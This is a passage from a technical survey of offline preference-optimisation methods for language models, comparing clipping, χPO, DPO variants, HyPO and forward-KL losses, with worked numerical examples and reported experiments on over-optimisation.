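Where clipping sets the gradient to zero, it removes the push on the ratio z but does not push it back towards 1. A penalty of (β/2)(z − 1)² does push it back, because it contributes a slope of −β(z − 1), which grows in magnitude as z moves further from 1.

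Clipping doesn't pull a ratio back once it leaves the interval, which matters because all responses share the model's parameters. Suppose two good responses to different prompts depend on one parameter, and a change that multiplies the second response's ratio by k multiplies the first's by k³. Both ratios start at 1 and are clipped at 1.2. The first response's gradient becomes zero when its ratio reaches 1.2, but the second response's gradient keeps changing the parameter until its own ratio reaches 1.2. By then the first ratio is 1.2³, or about 1.73.

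Wang and colleagues prove more generally that a ratio already outside the interval moves further out after a small enough step if the total gradient points in a direction that increases its distance from the interval. Across a million samples from control tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. With ε = 0.2, ratios above 4 occurred on almost all tasks. Momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps, can add to the drift.

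Another problem is that the surrogate does not include the ratios of responses that nobody sampled. Suppose the only sampled response keeps its reference probability of 0.5, while the policy moves the other half of its probability onto a response with a reference probability of 0.0001. The sampled ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect, but the coverage coefficient is about 2,500. Wang and colleagues show that with three or more actions, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one can be infinite while the sampled ratio stays in the interval. This problem is more serious offline, because no later batch will include the newly favoured response.

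One remedy is to tilt the flat part of the surrogate so that its gradient pushes the ratio back towards the interval, which Wang and colleagues call a rollback. They combine it with a trigger based on KL divergence instead of the ratio, and report better performance from fewer samples. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (2020) argues that a rollback can make training oscillate at very large ratios, and that it adds a slope setting whose suitable values range from 0.02 to 0.3.

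### Clipped ratios in offline training

*Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhuang, Lei et al., 2023) applied PPO's clipped surrogate to offline control. The method first trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, then improves it while clipping the probability ratio z to the interval 1 ± 2ε. The factor of 2 appears because the average of |z − 1| is twice the total variation distance, which the paper's theory uses to measure departure.

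After each successful improvement, the new policy replaces the old one in the denominator of the ratio, so small departures can compound. Ten rounds with a limit of 1.2 would allow a ratio of 6.2 to the original policy. To prevent this, Zhuang and colleagues shrink ε by 4% per step for the first 200 steps. They tracked the ratio to the imitation policy on two tasks, and it stayed within the intended range when ε shrank but could leave that range otherwise.

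Over 20 tasks from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, the method scored 1,253 in total, compared with 831 for imitation and 970 for the best alternative. Its lead was smaller on the nine locomotion tasks, at 751 to 699. These results do not isolate the effect of the clip, because the method also needs a learned value function to score actions that the policy samples, which may not be in the data. Keeping the original value estimate worked better than updating it as the policy changed. The published algorithm accepts a new policy only if its expected return is higher, which cannot be measured directly from a fixed dataset.

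For language models, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, introduced a method called A-LoL. It needs a score for each response instead of a comparison between two. The gradient step for a response y is

A · clip(z, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · gradient of log π(y).

A-LoL clips the weight that multiplies the gradient and omits PPO's minimum, so its clipping has a different effect from PPO's, although Baheti and colleagues describe A-LoL as a form of one-step PPO on fixed data. With A = +1, z = 1.5 and ε = 0.2, the gradient of PPO's surrogate is zero, while A-LoL still raises the response's probability, with a weight of 1.2. The clip therefore limits the size of each step but never stops the policy from moving further. A-LoL also discards responses with negative advantages, so every remaining update raises the probability of its response.

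Limiting the step size was still essential, because the loss became undefined in a run without the clip. The main experiments used ε = 0.9, which limits each weight to between 0.1 and 1.9. Even with this wide interval, 66% of the weights were above it and 23% below it before clipping, so nearly nine in ten responses ended up with a weight at one of the endpoints. A response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so 100 tokens with a ratio of 1.02 each give a ratio of 7.2. In a variant that clips each token's ratio separately, only 24% of the token ratios fell outside the interval.

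Baheti and colleagues compared the methods on conversations about helpfulness and safety, with a 7-billion-parameter model and three random seeds:

| Method | Average reward | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred responses | 51.9 | 43 |
| A-LoL with all weights set to 1 | 56.4 | 41 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42 |
| A-LoL with token-level weights | 57.6 | 40 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 67 |

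A-LoL keeps most of its gain over imitation without the ratio, so the gain must come mainly from the advantages. Human judges compared each method's responses with the dataset's own good responses. On helpfulness, they preferred A-LoL's responses in 53.5% of cases and DPO's in 47.8%. On safety, they preferred A-LoL's in 46.7% and DPO's in 53.5%, though with only about 45 comparisons for each method.

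### The bias and variance of capped weights

The weights in A-LoL come from importance sampling, a way to estimate one policy's performance from another policy's samples. Averaging z times the reward over responses from the reference gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected reward, but a few samples with very large weights can dominate the average. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that such weights, though valid in theory, can cause sudden changes in the policy and even make it forget what it had learned.

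Suppose a response has probability 0.01 under the reference and 0.5 under the policy, so its weight is 50. Its reward is 1 and every other response has a reward of 0, so the policy's true expected reward is 0.5. A single sample gives an estimate of 50 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of 24.75. Capping the weight at 5 reduces the variance to 0.25 but lowers the average estimate to 0.05. The root-mean-square error combines the two effects:

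| Cap on the weight | Average estimate | Error with 100 samples | Error with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

More data reduces the variance but not the bias. The cap of 5 gives a smaller error than no cap only with fewer than 121 samples, so a cap that helps on a small dataset can hurt on a large one. Markowitz and Staley describe a similar trade-off in PPO, which omits products of ratios over many time steps. This biases the updates but makes their variance much lower.

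Here the cap lowers the estimate for a policy that the data cover poorly, as pessimism would, but only because the reward is positive. If the rare response had a reward of −1, the true average would be −0.5 and the capped estimate −0.05, so a bad policy would look almost harmless. PPO's minimum avoids this by leaving large ratios uncapped when the advantage is negative, and A-LoL avoids it by discarding responses with negative advantage. Variants of DPO that use importance weights must deal with the same trade-off.

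### Clipping a reward difference

χPO, the chi-squared version of DPO that Huang and colleagues proposed, clips a different quantity. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, its loss is

−log σ(clip(Δ, −2R, 2R)), with Δ = β · φ(z(a)) − β · φ(z(b)),

where φ(z) = z + log z and the true rewards range from 0 to R. Inside the interval, a gradient step pushes Δ up with a strength of σ(−Δ), as in DPO. Outside, the loss is constant and the push is zero. With R = 1:

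| Reward difference Δ | Push without the clip | Push with the clip |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

At Δ = 3, where the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, the clip removes only a small gradient, but at Δ = −3, where the ranking is badly wrong, it removes nearly the largest gradient possible. PPO's minimum preserves such corrections. Capping only the upper side would also preserve the correction here, but Huang and colleagues' guarantee is for the two-sided clip.

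How often this matters depends on β. Training starts at Δ = 0, and a pair's own gradient can only raise Δ, so it takes updates from other pairs to push Δ below −2 or bring it back. If the probability of the preferred response is unchanged, Δ reaches −2 when the rejected response becomes about 18 times as likely as under the reference with β = 0.1, but only 2.2 times as likely with β = 1.

Clipping the difference also does not prevent both responses from losing probability together. In the introduction's example, training could raise the preferred response's ratio to 1.5 and lower the rejected one's to 0.5, or it could lower both, to 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. DPO's loss is lower when both fall. With β = 0.1, the χPO difference is 0.210 when the preferred response rises and 0.201 when both fall, so χPO's loss is slightly lower for the better outcome, in which the preferred response rises. If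 the rejected response's ratio falls to 0.05 instead of 0.1, the second difference becomes 0.275, and χPO's loss is then also lower when both fall. All these differences are far inside the clipping range, so clipping does not change them.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the logarithm in DPO's loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains a factor of one over that probability, so it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Driving that probability to zero therefore minimises the loss almost regardless of what happens to the preferred response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both responses fell sharply after DPO training, and identifies their similarity as an important cause. When the two responses share most of their content, an update that makes one less likely tends to affect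 the other.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability during successful training. The displacement is benign if the probability shifts to equally good responses and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement can occur even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers.

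### Penalties that act on one side

DPO-Positive addresses the problem by adding a term that acts only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference. In Cho and colleagues' account, its loss is

−log σ(β log z(a) − β log z(b) − λ · max(0, −β log z(a))),

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. Above a ratio of 1 this is ordinary DPO. Below it, the expression inside σ becomes β · ((1 + λ) log z(a) − log z(b)), so the push to raise the preferred response is 1 + λ times as strong as the push to lower the rejected one. Unlike a clip, the term pulls the policy back.

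With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, ratios of 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one give a loss of 0.790, which is above the starting value of 0.693. DPO's loss for the same ratios is 0.616. But if the rejected response's ratio falls below 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, the loss drops below its starting value even though the preferred response is still at half its original probability. Cho and colleagues' main objection is that a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can outweigh the penalty.

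Adding an imitation term for the preferred response avoids the threshold, but that term is always active. Cho and colleagues note that, at common settings, its gradient on the preferred response is at least ten times DPO's and does not shrink as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Training can then move the model far from the reference.

They propose limiting the benefit of lowering the rejected response instead. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces z(b) in the loss with m · z(b) + 1 − m, for some m between 0 and 1. With m = 0.5 this quantity cannot fall below 0.5, even if the rejected response disappears. For a single pair, any loss no higher than the starting value requires

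z(a) ≥ m · z(b) + 1 − m ≥ 1 − m,

so the preferred response keeps at least half its reference probability. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while one pair's loss rises, and the bound no longer follows for each pair.

### When the reference prefers the rejected response

All these methods treat the reference as worth staying close to. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examine pairs for which the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. They call these pairs "pessimistic", a use of the word unrelated to cautious reward estimates. About 45% of the pairs in the UltraFeedback preference dataset were pessimistic even for a reference that had already had preference training.

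Let M be the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and M_ref the same margin under the reference. DPO's gradient has a weight of σ(−β(M − M_ref)), which depends only on the improvement over the reference, so it can become small while the rejected response is still more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β = 1, M_ref = −3 and M = −1. The policy has improved by 2, so the weight is down to 0.12, but the preferred response is still only 0.37 times as likely as the rejected one.

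HyPO replaces M_ref with max(0, M_ref), which raises the weight in the example to σ(1), or 0.73. The clip changes nothing when the reference already ranks the pair correctly. It never makes the gradient vanish, because M_ref doesn't depend on the policy. With β = 0.1, the weight in the example would be 0.45 without the clip and 0.52 with it, so the correction matters mainly when the margins are large compared with 1/β. That can happen for long responses, whose log probabilities are sums over many tokens.

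In a comparison with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reference and settings, HyPO ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly by probability, against 55.9% for DPO. It also won 55.9% of direct comparisons between the two models' answers. Yuan and colleagues' headline result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four models and two benchmarks. This result is less informative about the clip because those runs also used a stronger reference and required an extra margin of 10 on every pair. In their ablation with Llama 3 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers, the full method averaged 8.9 percentage points above DPO, and the version with only the clip averaged about 4.7 points above.

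The gain comes from holding the policy less closely to the reference. To reach the same loss on a pair with M_ref = −3, HyPO needs z(a)/z(b) to be e³ (about 20) times as large as DPO does. DPO's exact link to the KL-regularised objective no longer holds for these pairs. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the change could amplify label noise, because HyPO pushes harder towards the wrong answer when the annotator is wrong and the reference is right. They trained every model for only one epoch, so their results do not show whether the larger ratios lead to over-optimisation in longer training.

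## Training experiments on over-optimisation and the choice of divergence

A single pass through the data can be too much training with DPO. The broadest evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which compares three losses at three model sizes and seven values of β.

### Three losses at three model sizes

The researchers used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with about 92,000 comparisons between summaries, to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on summaries to obtain a reference policy, then trained it on the comparisons for one epoch (one pass through the data). GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the dataset's own on 256 held-out posts. With so few posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the pattern across runs matters more than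 any single result.

The experiments covered IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) as well as DPO. All three losses depend on the difference in implicit reward, x = β log z(a) − β log z(b), between a preferred response a and a rejected response b. DPO's loss is −log σ(x), SLiC's is max(0, 1 − x) and IPO's is (x − 1)². The table shows how strongly a gradient step pushes x upwards under each loss.

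| Difference x | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | −4 |

DPO keeps pushing x upward, however large x already is. SLiC stops pushing at x = 1, as a clip would, and IPO pulls x back towards 1 if it goes higher. Even x = 1 is far from the reference, because it requires z(a)/z(b) to equal exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

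With DPO, IPO and SLiC alike, the win rate first rose and then fell as β decreased and the KL divergence grew. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, while IPO ended with a lower KL at the same β and over-optimised less. This is consistent with IPO's gradient reversing when the preference margin exceeds its target, whereas the gradients of DPO and SLiC only shrink or vanish as the margin grows, although the losses also differ in other ways.

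At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models and started to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. The researchers found similar humps for DPO and SLiC when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue dataset.

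Most runs with a weak constraint reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. A quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps, or 23,000 comparisons, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150 steps. The model had not seen any comparison twice, so repeated data can't explain the decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their curve. The results are therefore good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but not good evidence for the logarithm in their formula.

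### Why DPO over-optimises without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* attributes over-optimisation in DPO to comparisons that do not determine a unique policy. Suppose one annotator prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and the data do not include response C. If the reference gives A and B equal probability, every policy that also gives them equal probability minimises DPO's loss. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C give the same loss as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98.

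The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem in which each path through a tree stands for a response. The training data consisted of three demonstrations and one comparison. At β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three losses moved substantial probability onto a few paths outside the comparison, although the DPO results varied a lot between repeats.

One reason a small β may make this worse appears when each token is treated as a separate decision. The implicit value of a partly written response is then

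V = β · log(average of exp(Q/β) over next tokens from the reference),

where Q is the value of continuing with a given token. Suppose the reference considers ten tokens equally likely. Nine of them have a value of 0, and the tenth, which never occurs in the data, has a mistaken value of 1. Then V is 0.16 at β = 1, 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.98 at β = 0.01. At small β, a single overestimate determines almost the whole value, as it did for the greedy learner in the bandit with 1,000 options. This is an interpretation of DPO, and the experiments do not test it directly.

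Length is one feature the model can exploit. Earlier work had found that DPO amplifies a preference for longer answers in the data, so the researchers added a length correction to the loss for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

Length alone explained more of the variation in implicit reward in the smallest model than in larger ones, and more in runs that stayed closer to the reference. A larger β limits how far the policy moves from the reference, but the policy may still learn a crude rule based on length.

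### Warning signs during training

Developers could avoid much of the damage by stopping when the win rate peaks, but the usual training metrics do not show when that happens. Within each model size, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the loss or the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs.

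A fall in the probability of the preferred response is not necessarily a sign of failure. On held-out data, the win rate at first improved as this probability fell below its level under the reference policy, and dropped only after the probability had fallen further.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied this relationship in larger models. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's. One dataset was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training comparisons, and the other had more than 100,000 comparisons that also covered code, safety and tool use. For each loss they tried six settings of its main parameter and trained for at most one epoch. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers to 433 prompts against those of other models,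 such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Neither a higher probability for the preferred response nor a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses reliably gave better answers. On UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter runs with very large gaps got worse, especially under DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the epoch. Models that combined a high probability for preferred responses with a low one for rejected responses did not always give the best results.

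A quadratic curve relating answer quality to the preferred response's log probability had about 25% less error than a straight line. Some improvement is automatic, because a quadratic can always fit at least as well as a line. Many of the points also come from the same runs, so they are not independent. The curve's hump is still consistent with the one in the Pythia experiments.

These results complicate the case for adding an imitation term to keep the preferred response likely, as the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron did. Shi and colleagues report that a higher probability of the preferred response goes with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower one goes with more varied answers and better performance on new prompts. A moderate fall in that probability may therefore be harmless or even useful, and the problem is recognising when it has gone too far.

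They propose two warning signs that a developer can compute without a judge. The first is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. If two tokens share all the probability and the preferred one falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit. If the preferred token falls further to 0.1, the entropy returns to 0.47 because the other token now has a probability of 0.9. The entropy therefore starts to fall when the preferred token stops being the most likely. The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, which makes the output more random and can make the model switch languages partway through an answer.

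Shi and colleagues report that both signs predicted declining quality under different kinds of regularisation. A developer with only offline data could use them to decide when to stop training, though they do not prevent over-optimisation, only detect it.

### χPO against DPO

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the same summarisation task. χPO penalises large density ratios more strongly, which should prevent over-optimisation. They trained the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds per setting. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the fine-tuning dataset. Both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64.

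Huang and colleagues regard one epoch at β = 0.05 as a standard setting for DPO. To provoke over-optimisation, they also trained for longer and reduced β to 0.005. The table gives win rates with standard errors. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the two methods' errors are independent.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
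| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 0.7 ± 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 10.0 ± 1.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 35.9 ± 4.2 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 49.4 ± 2.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.1 ± 0.8 |

DPO and χPO show no clear difference at the standard setting. χPO's advantage appears with longer training and becomes very large when β is small. After four epochs at β = 0.005, the judge preferred DPO's summary for only about 3 of the 512 posts, but still preferred χPO's for about half.

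χPO is not immune, however. At β = 0.05 it lost 8.5 points between the first epoch and the fourth, and its one-epoch win rate was about 6 points lower at the smaller β. Huang and colleagues describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in this comparison differ only by a factor of ten.

They also tracked two-epoch runs every 250 steps. DPO peaked after about half an epoch, with large differences between seeds, and then declined. χPO kept improving and levelled off during the second epoch. Stopping DPO early would therefore have avoided much of its loss in performance, but only if the developer had known when to stop.

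χPO also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence than DPO did at the same β. That alone does not show a better trade-off, because the same β sets different penalties in the two methods. A DPO run with a larger β would also stay closer to the reference, but the comparison includes no DPO run with β above 0.05.

It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from the chi-squared divergence itself. Plain χPO was sometimes unstable in training, so Huang and colleagues replaced its link function z + log z with

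z^α + γ · log z,

along with a clip for numerical stability. They describe a small grid search over α = ¼ or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1. Their list of final settings gives α as 1.25 or 2.00, which matches the grid if those numbers are 1 + α. On that reading, only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used the full chi-squared penalty. The other five rows used the fourth root of z, which gives a penalty between chi-squared and KL.

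At β = 0.05, with rewards between 0 and 1, the fourth root raises the limit on the optimal policy's density ratio from 21 to 21⁴, or about 194,000, which is still far below the limit of 485 million under KL. Huang and colleagues say that such intermediate divergences also have single-policy guarantees, at a slower rate, but they do not write out the proof.

On this reading, the settings at β = 0.005 were α = ¼ and γ = 0.1. The implicit reward then changes with log z at a rate of β · (¼ · z^¼ + 0.1), compared with β for DPO. This rate is 0.35 times DPO's at a ratio of 1 and exceeds DPO's only at ratios above about 170. The penalty was therefore weaker than DPO's near the reference, which suggests that the robustness came from the penalty's steeper rise at large ratios. Whole summaries easily reach such ratios, since 50 tokens that are each 11% more likely give a ratio of about 185. Another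 possible cause is that the new link rewards raising the preferred response's probability more than lowering the rejected one's, whereas DPO rewards both equally.

The grid search also gave χPO a small advantage, because its extra parameters varied between rows and DPO had none to tune. If Huang and colleagues chose among four equally good settings by win rate, chance would raise the winner's measured win rate by about one standard error. This could explain the 0.7-point difference at the standard setting but not the gaps of 10 to 50 points.

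It is unclear whether the result extends to larger models. Over-optimisation was worst at 1 billion parameters in the Pythia experiments with three losses, so χPO had more room to improve at that size than it might at 7 billion. IPO would also have been a harder baseline to beat than DPO, because it over-optimised less in those experiments.

### Comparisons after equal tuning

χPO's results are strongest at settings that a careful developer would not choose for DPO on this task, so it matters how much the choice of loss counts when every method has good settings. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods after a search over β and the learning rate for each. Most methods went through at least six values of β and up to four learning rates, and the whole project took about 651 GPU-days. χPO was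 not among the eight.

On TL;DR, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons with the dataset's summaries. Each of these win rates was measured on 500 posts and has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the ranking among the seven means little. The eighth method, ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), won 87.2%.

Tuning also had a large effect on ASFT. Its original loss has no β, and when Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, the win rate on this task rose by 43.4 points. A comparison using the original version would have shown a huge gap between methods, mostly because of their settings.

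Differences did appear on the more varied UltraFeedback data. Gorbatovski and colleagues divide the methods into pairwise ones, such as DPO and IPO, whose loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and pointwise ones, which also push each score up or down separately. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the four pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, while the four pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. There are 70 ways to choose four methods out of eight, so the probability that the pairwise methods would take the top four places by chance is 1/70, or about 0.014.

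Mistral 7B showed the same division on every measure, but results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity by shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt, even when the model already ranks them correctly. They suggest this matters at intermediate difficulty, because an easy task leaves spare capacity and a hard task is too difficult for both kinds of method.

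χPO would count as pairwise, because its loss depends on a difference between two implicit rewards. If the pattern holds for it, a well-tuned χPO should perform about as well as a well-tuned DPO. The best results in Huang and colleagues' experiment, 56.5% and 55.8%, fit that expectation.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured peak performance, choosing settings by the quality of the resulting models, and their main comparisons use one epoch of preference training. Huang and colleagues measured performance under poor settings. χPO may therefore add little for a developer who can do two dozen training runs and compare the results with a reliable judge, but it could help a lot when β has to be chosen without such feedback.

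The best β is also hard to guess in advance. For DPO, the tuned values in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments were:

| Model and task | Best β for DPO |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 |

DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 therefore does not occur in every setting. The same β was the best one for Mistral 7B, and an even smaller one was best for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The best value in the table varies more than thirtyfold, which suggests that robustness to β is a practical advantage. The table also shows that a weak penalty can be the right choice for a larger model trained for one epoch.

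### Forward KL and the shape of the link function

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested a different divergence, the forward KL, which is the average of −log z over responses from the reference. Their loss comes from f-DPO, a family of methods that replace DPO's penalty with other f-divergences.

The link function for forward KL is −1/z. Its shape is almost the opposite of χPO's, as the next table shows. Each entry is the derivative of the implicit reward with respect to log z, in units of β.

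| Density ratio z | Forward KL | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 11 |

Forward KL strongly penalises making a response rarer than under the reference, but barely penalises making it much more common. If large ratios of policy to reference probability are the main danger, forward KL should do worse than DPO. It also has a drawback when the loss compares two responses, because once the rejected response has become rare, lowering its probability further improves the loss much more than raising the probability of the preferred one.

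The test used Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers without a judge. The table gives average success rates over six benchmarks. The pairwise and pointwise rows are each also averaged over four methods.

| Training | 7B model (%) | 14B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations only | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| Pairwise methods | 29.7 | 32.3 |
| Pointwise methods | 28.8 | 30.8 |
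| Forward KL, pairwise | 26.7 | 28.4 |
| Forward KL, pointwise | 26.4 | 27.5 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues emphasise that the pairwise version of forward KL beat the pointwise version at both sizes, in line with their main result. They conclude that the ranking type matters most and that the choice of score is secondary. Their results support this for the two scores in the main comparison, density ratios and odds, but not for forward KL. Pairwise forward KL scored 3.0 points below the average pairwise method at 7B and 3.9 points below it at 14B, while the pairwise and pointwise groups differed by only 0.8 and 1.5 points.

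The choice of divergence can therefore matter even after tuning, at least when the alternative penalises large ratios only weakly. Some of the gap may be due to less tuning, because forward KL was tried with two learning rates at 7B and one at 14B, while the main methods were tried with four. The result also does not show that a steeper penalty than DPO's would help. Forward KL's penalty is flatter than DPO's at large ratios and steeper at small ones, and either difference could explain its lower scores.

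## Other pessimistic objectives, their proofs and their tests

χPO uses the density ratio to judge how far the data support a response. Other methods keep DPO's logarithm and look for a low estimate of the reward elsewhere, for instance in the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons, or in the agreement of several separately trained models.

### From a worst-case reward to an imitation term

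The imitation term that developers often add to the DPO loss began as a practical fix. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a principle of pessimism.

They imagine an adversary who chooses the reward function. The adversary wants the policy to look bad but pays a price for fitting the comparisons poorly. For a single prompt, the learner picks the policy π that maximises

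min over r of { η · [average r under π − average r under π_base − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) },

where L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of r on the data. A larger η lets the adversary stray further from the best fit. The baseline policy π_base is there because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

Now suppose that swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the solution unchanged. The policy then responds to a known reward function r, and the best response is π_r, the same reweighted reference as in DPO. The bracket becomes β log Z − average r under π_base. Substituting r(y) = β log z(y) + β log Z cancels log Z and leaves only −β times the average of log z under π_base. The reference's own probabilities do not affect the minimum, so the training loss is

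DPO loss − ηβ · average of log π(y) over responses from π_base.

If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the second term is ordinary imitation.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive the same loss differently. They penalise each reward function by its optimal value, which is the highest average reward, after the KL penalty, that any policy could earn under it. A function that gives one unfamiliar response a very high reward has a high optimal value, so the penalty favours a function with a lower optimal value that fits the comparisons about as well. Adding a constant to every reward would change the optimal value without changing the fit to the comparisons. Cen and colleagues therefore fix the average reward under a chosen "calibration" policy at zero. This policy serves the same purpose as Liu and colleagues' baseline.

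When the calibration policy is the reference policy, the extra term is the forward KL divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that forward KL did worse than other losses when it replaced DPO's penalty, but here it supplements that penalty. Reversing the sign of the extra term gives an exploration method for online training, just as reversing a pessimistic margin gives an exploration bonus.

A small example from Liu and colleagues shows what the imitation term adds. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data consist of one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has zero probability, however the rest is divided, so a policy that gives half its probability to the worst response can still minimise the loss. The imitation term breaks the tie in favour of the first response.

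In the introduction's example, DPO's loss was lower when the preferred response's probability fell to 0.05 and the rejected one's fell further (0.616) than when the preferred response's probability rose to 0.15 (0.640). The imitation term favours the rise by ηβ · log 3, so with β = 0.1 it reverses this ranking only if η exceeds about 0.22. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005 in their experiments. At the start of training, a term of that size pushes the preferred response up only 1% as hard as DPO does. It may still matter when the two responses are similar, because DPO's upward and downward pushes then largely cancel, while nothing cancels the imitation term's push. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, η changes the direction of each pair's gradient, while β changes its size.

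### What the proofs require

Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for the original worst-case objective. With N comparisons and suitable settings, the loss in raw reward against any other policy π is of order

[(1 + e^R)² · (c² + 1) · √(log of the size of the reward class) + KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / √N,

where rewards range from 0 to R. The coefficient c measures how far an error that is small on the data can grow when one compares π with the baseline. If the baseline is the distribution that produced the responses, Cauchy–Schwarz shows that c² is at most the coverage coefficient of π, measured against that distribution.

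The factor (1 + e^R)² is about 14 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. It arises because annotators almost always agree when two rewards are far apart, so their comparisons carry little information about the size of a large gap. The bound is therefore better evidence of how the loss shrinks with more data than of how large it is for a given dataset.

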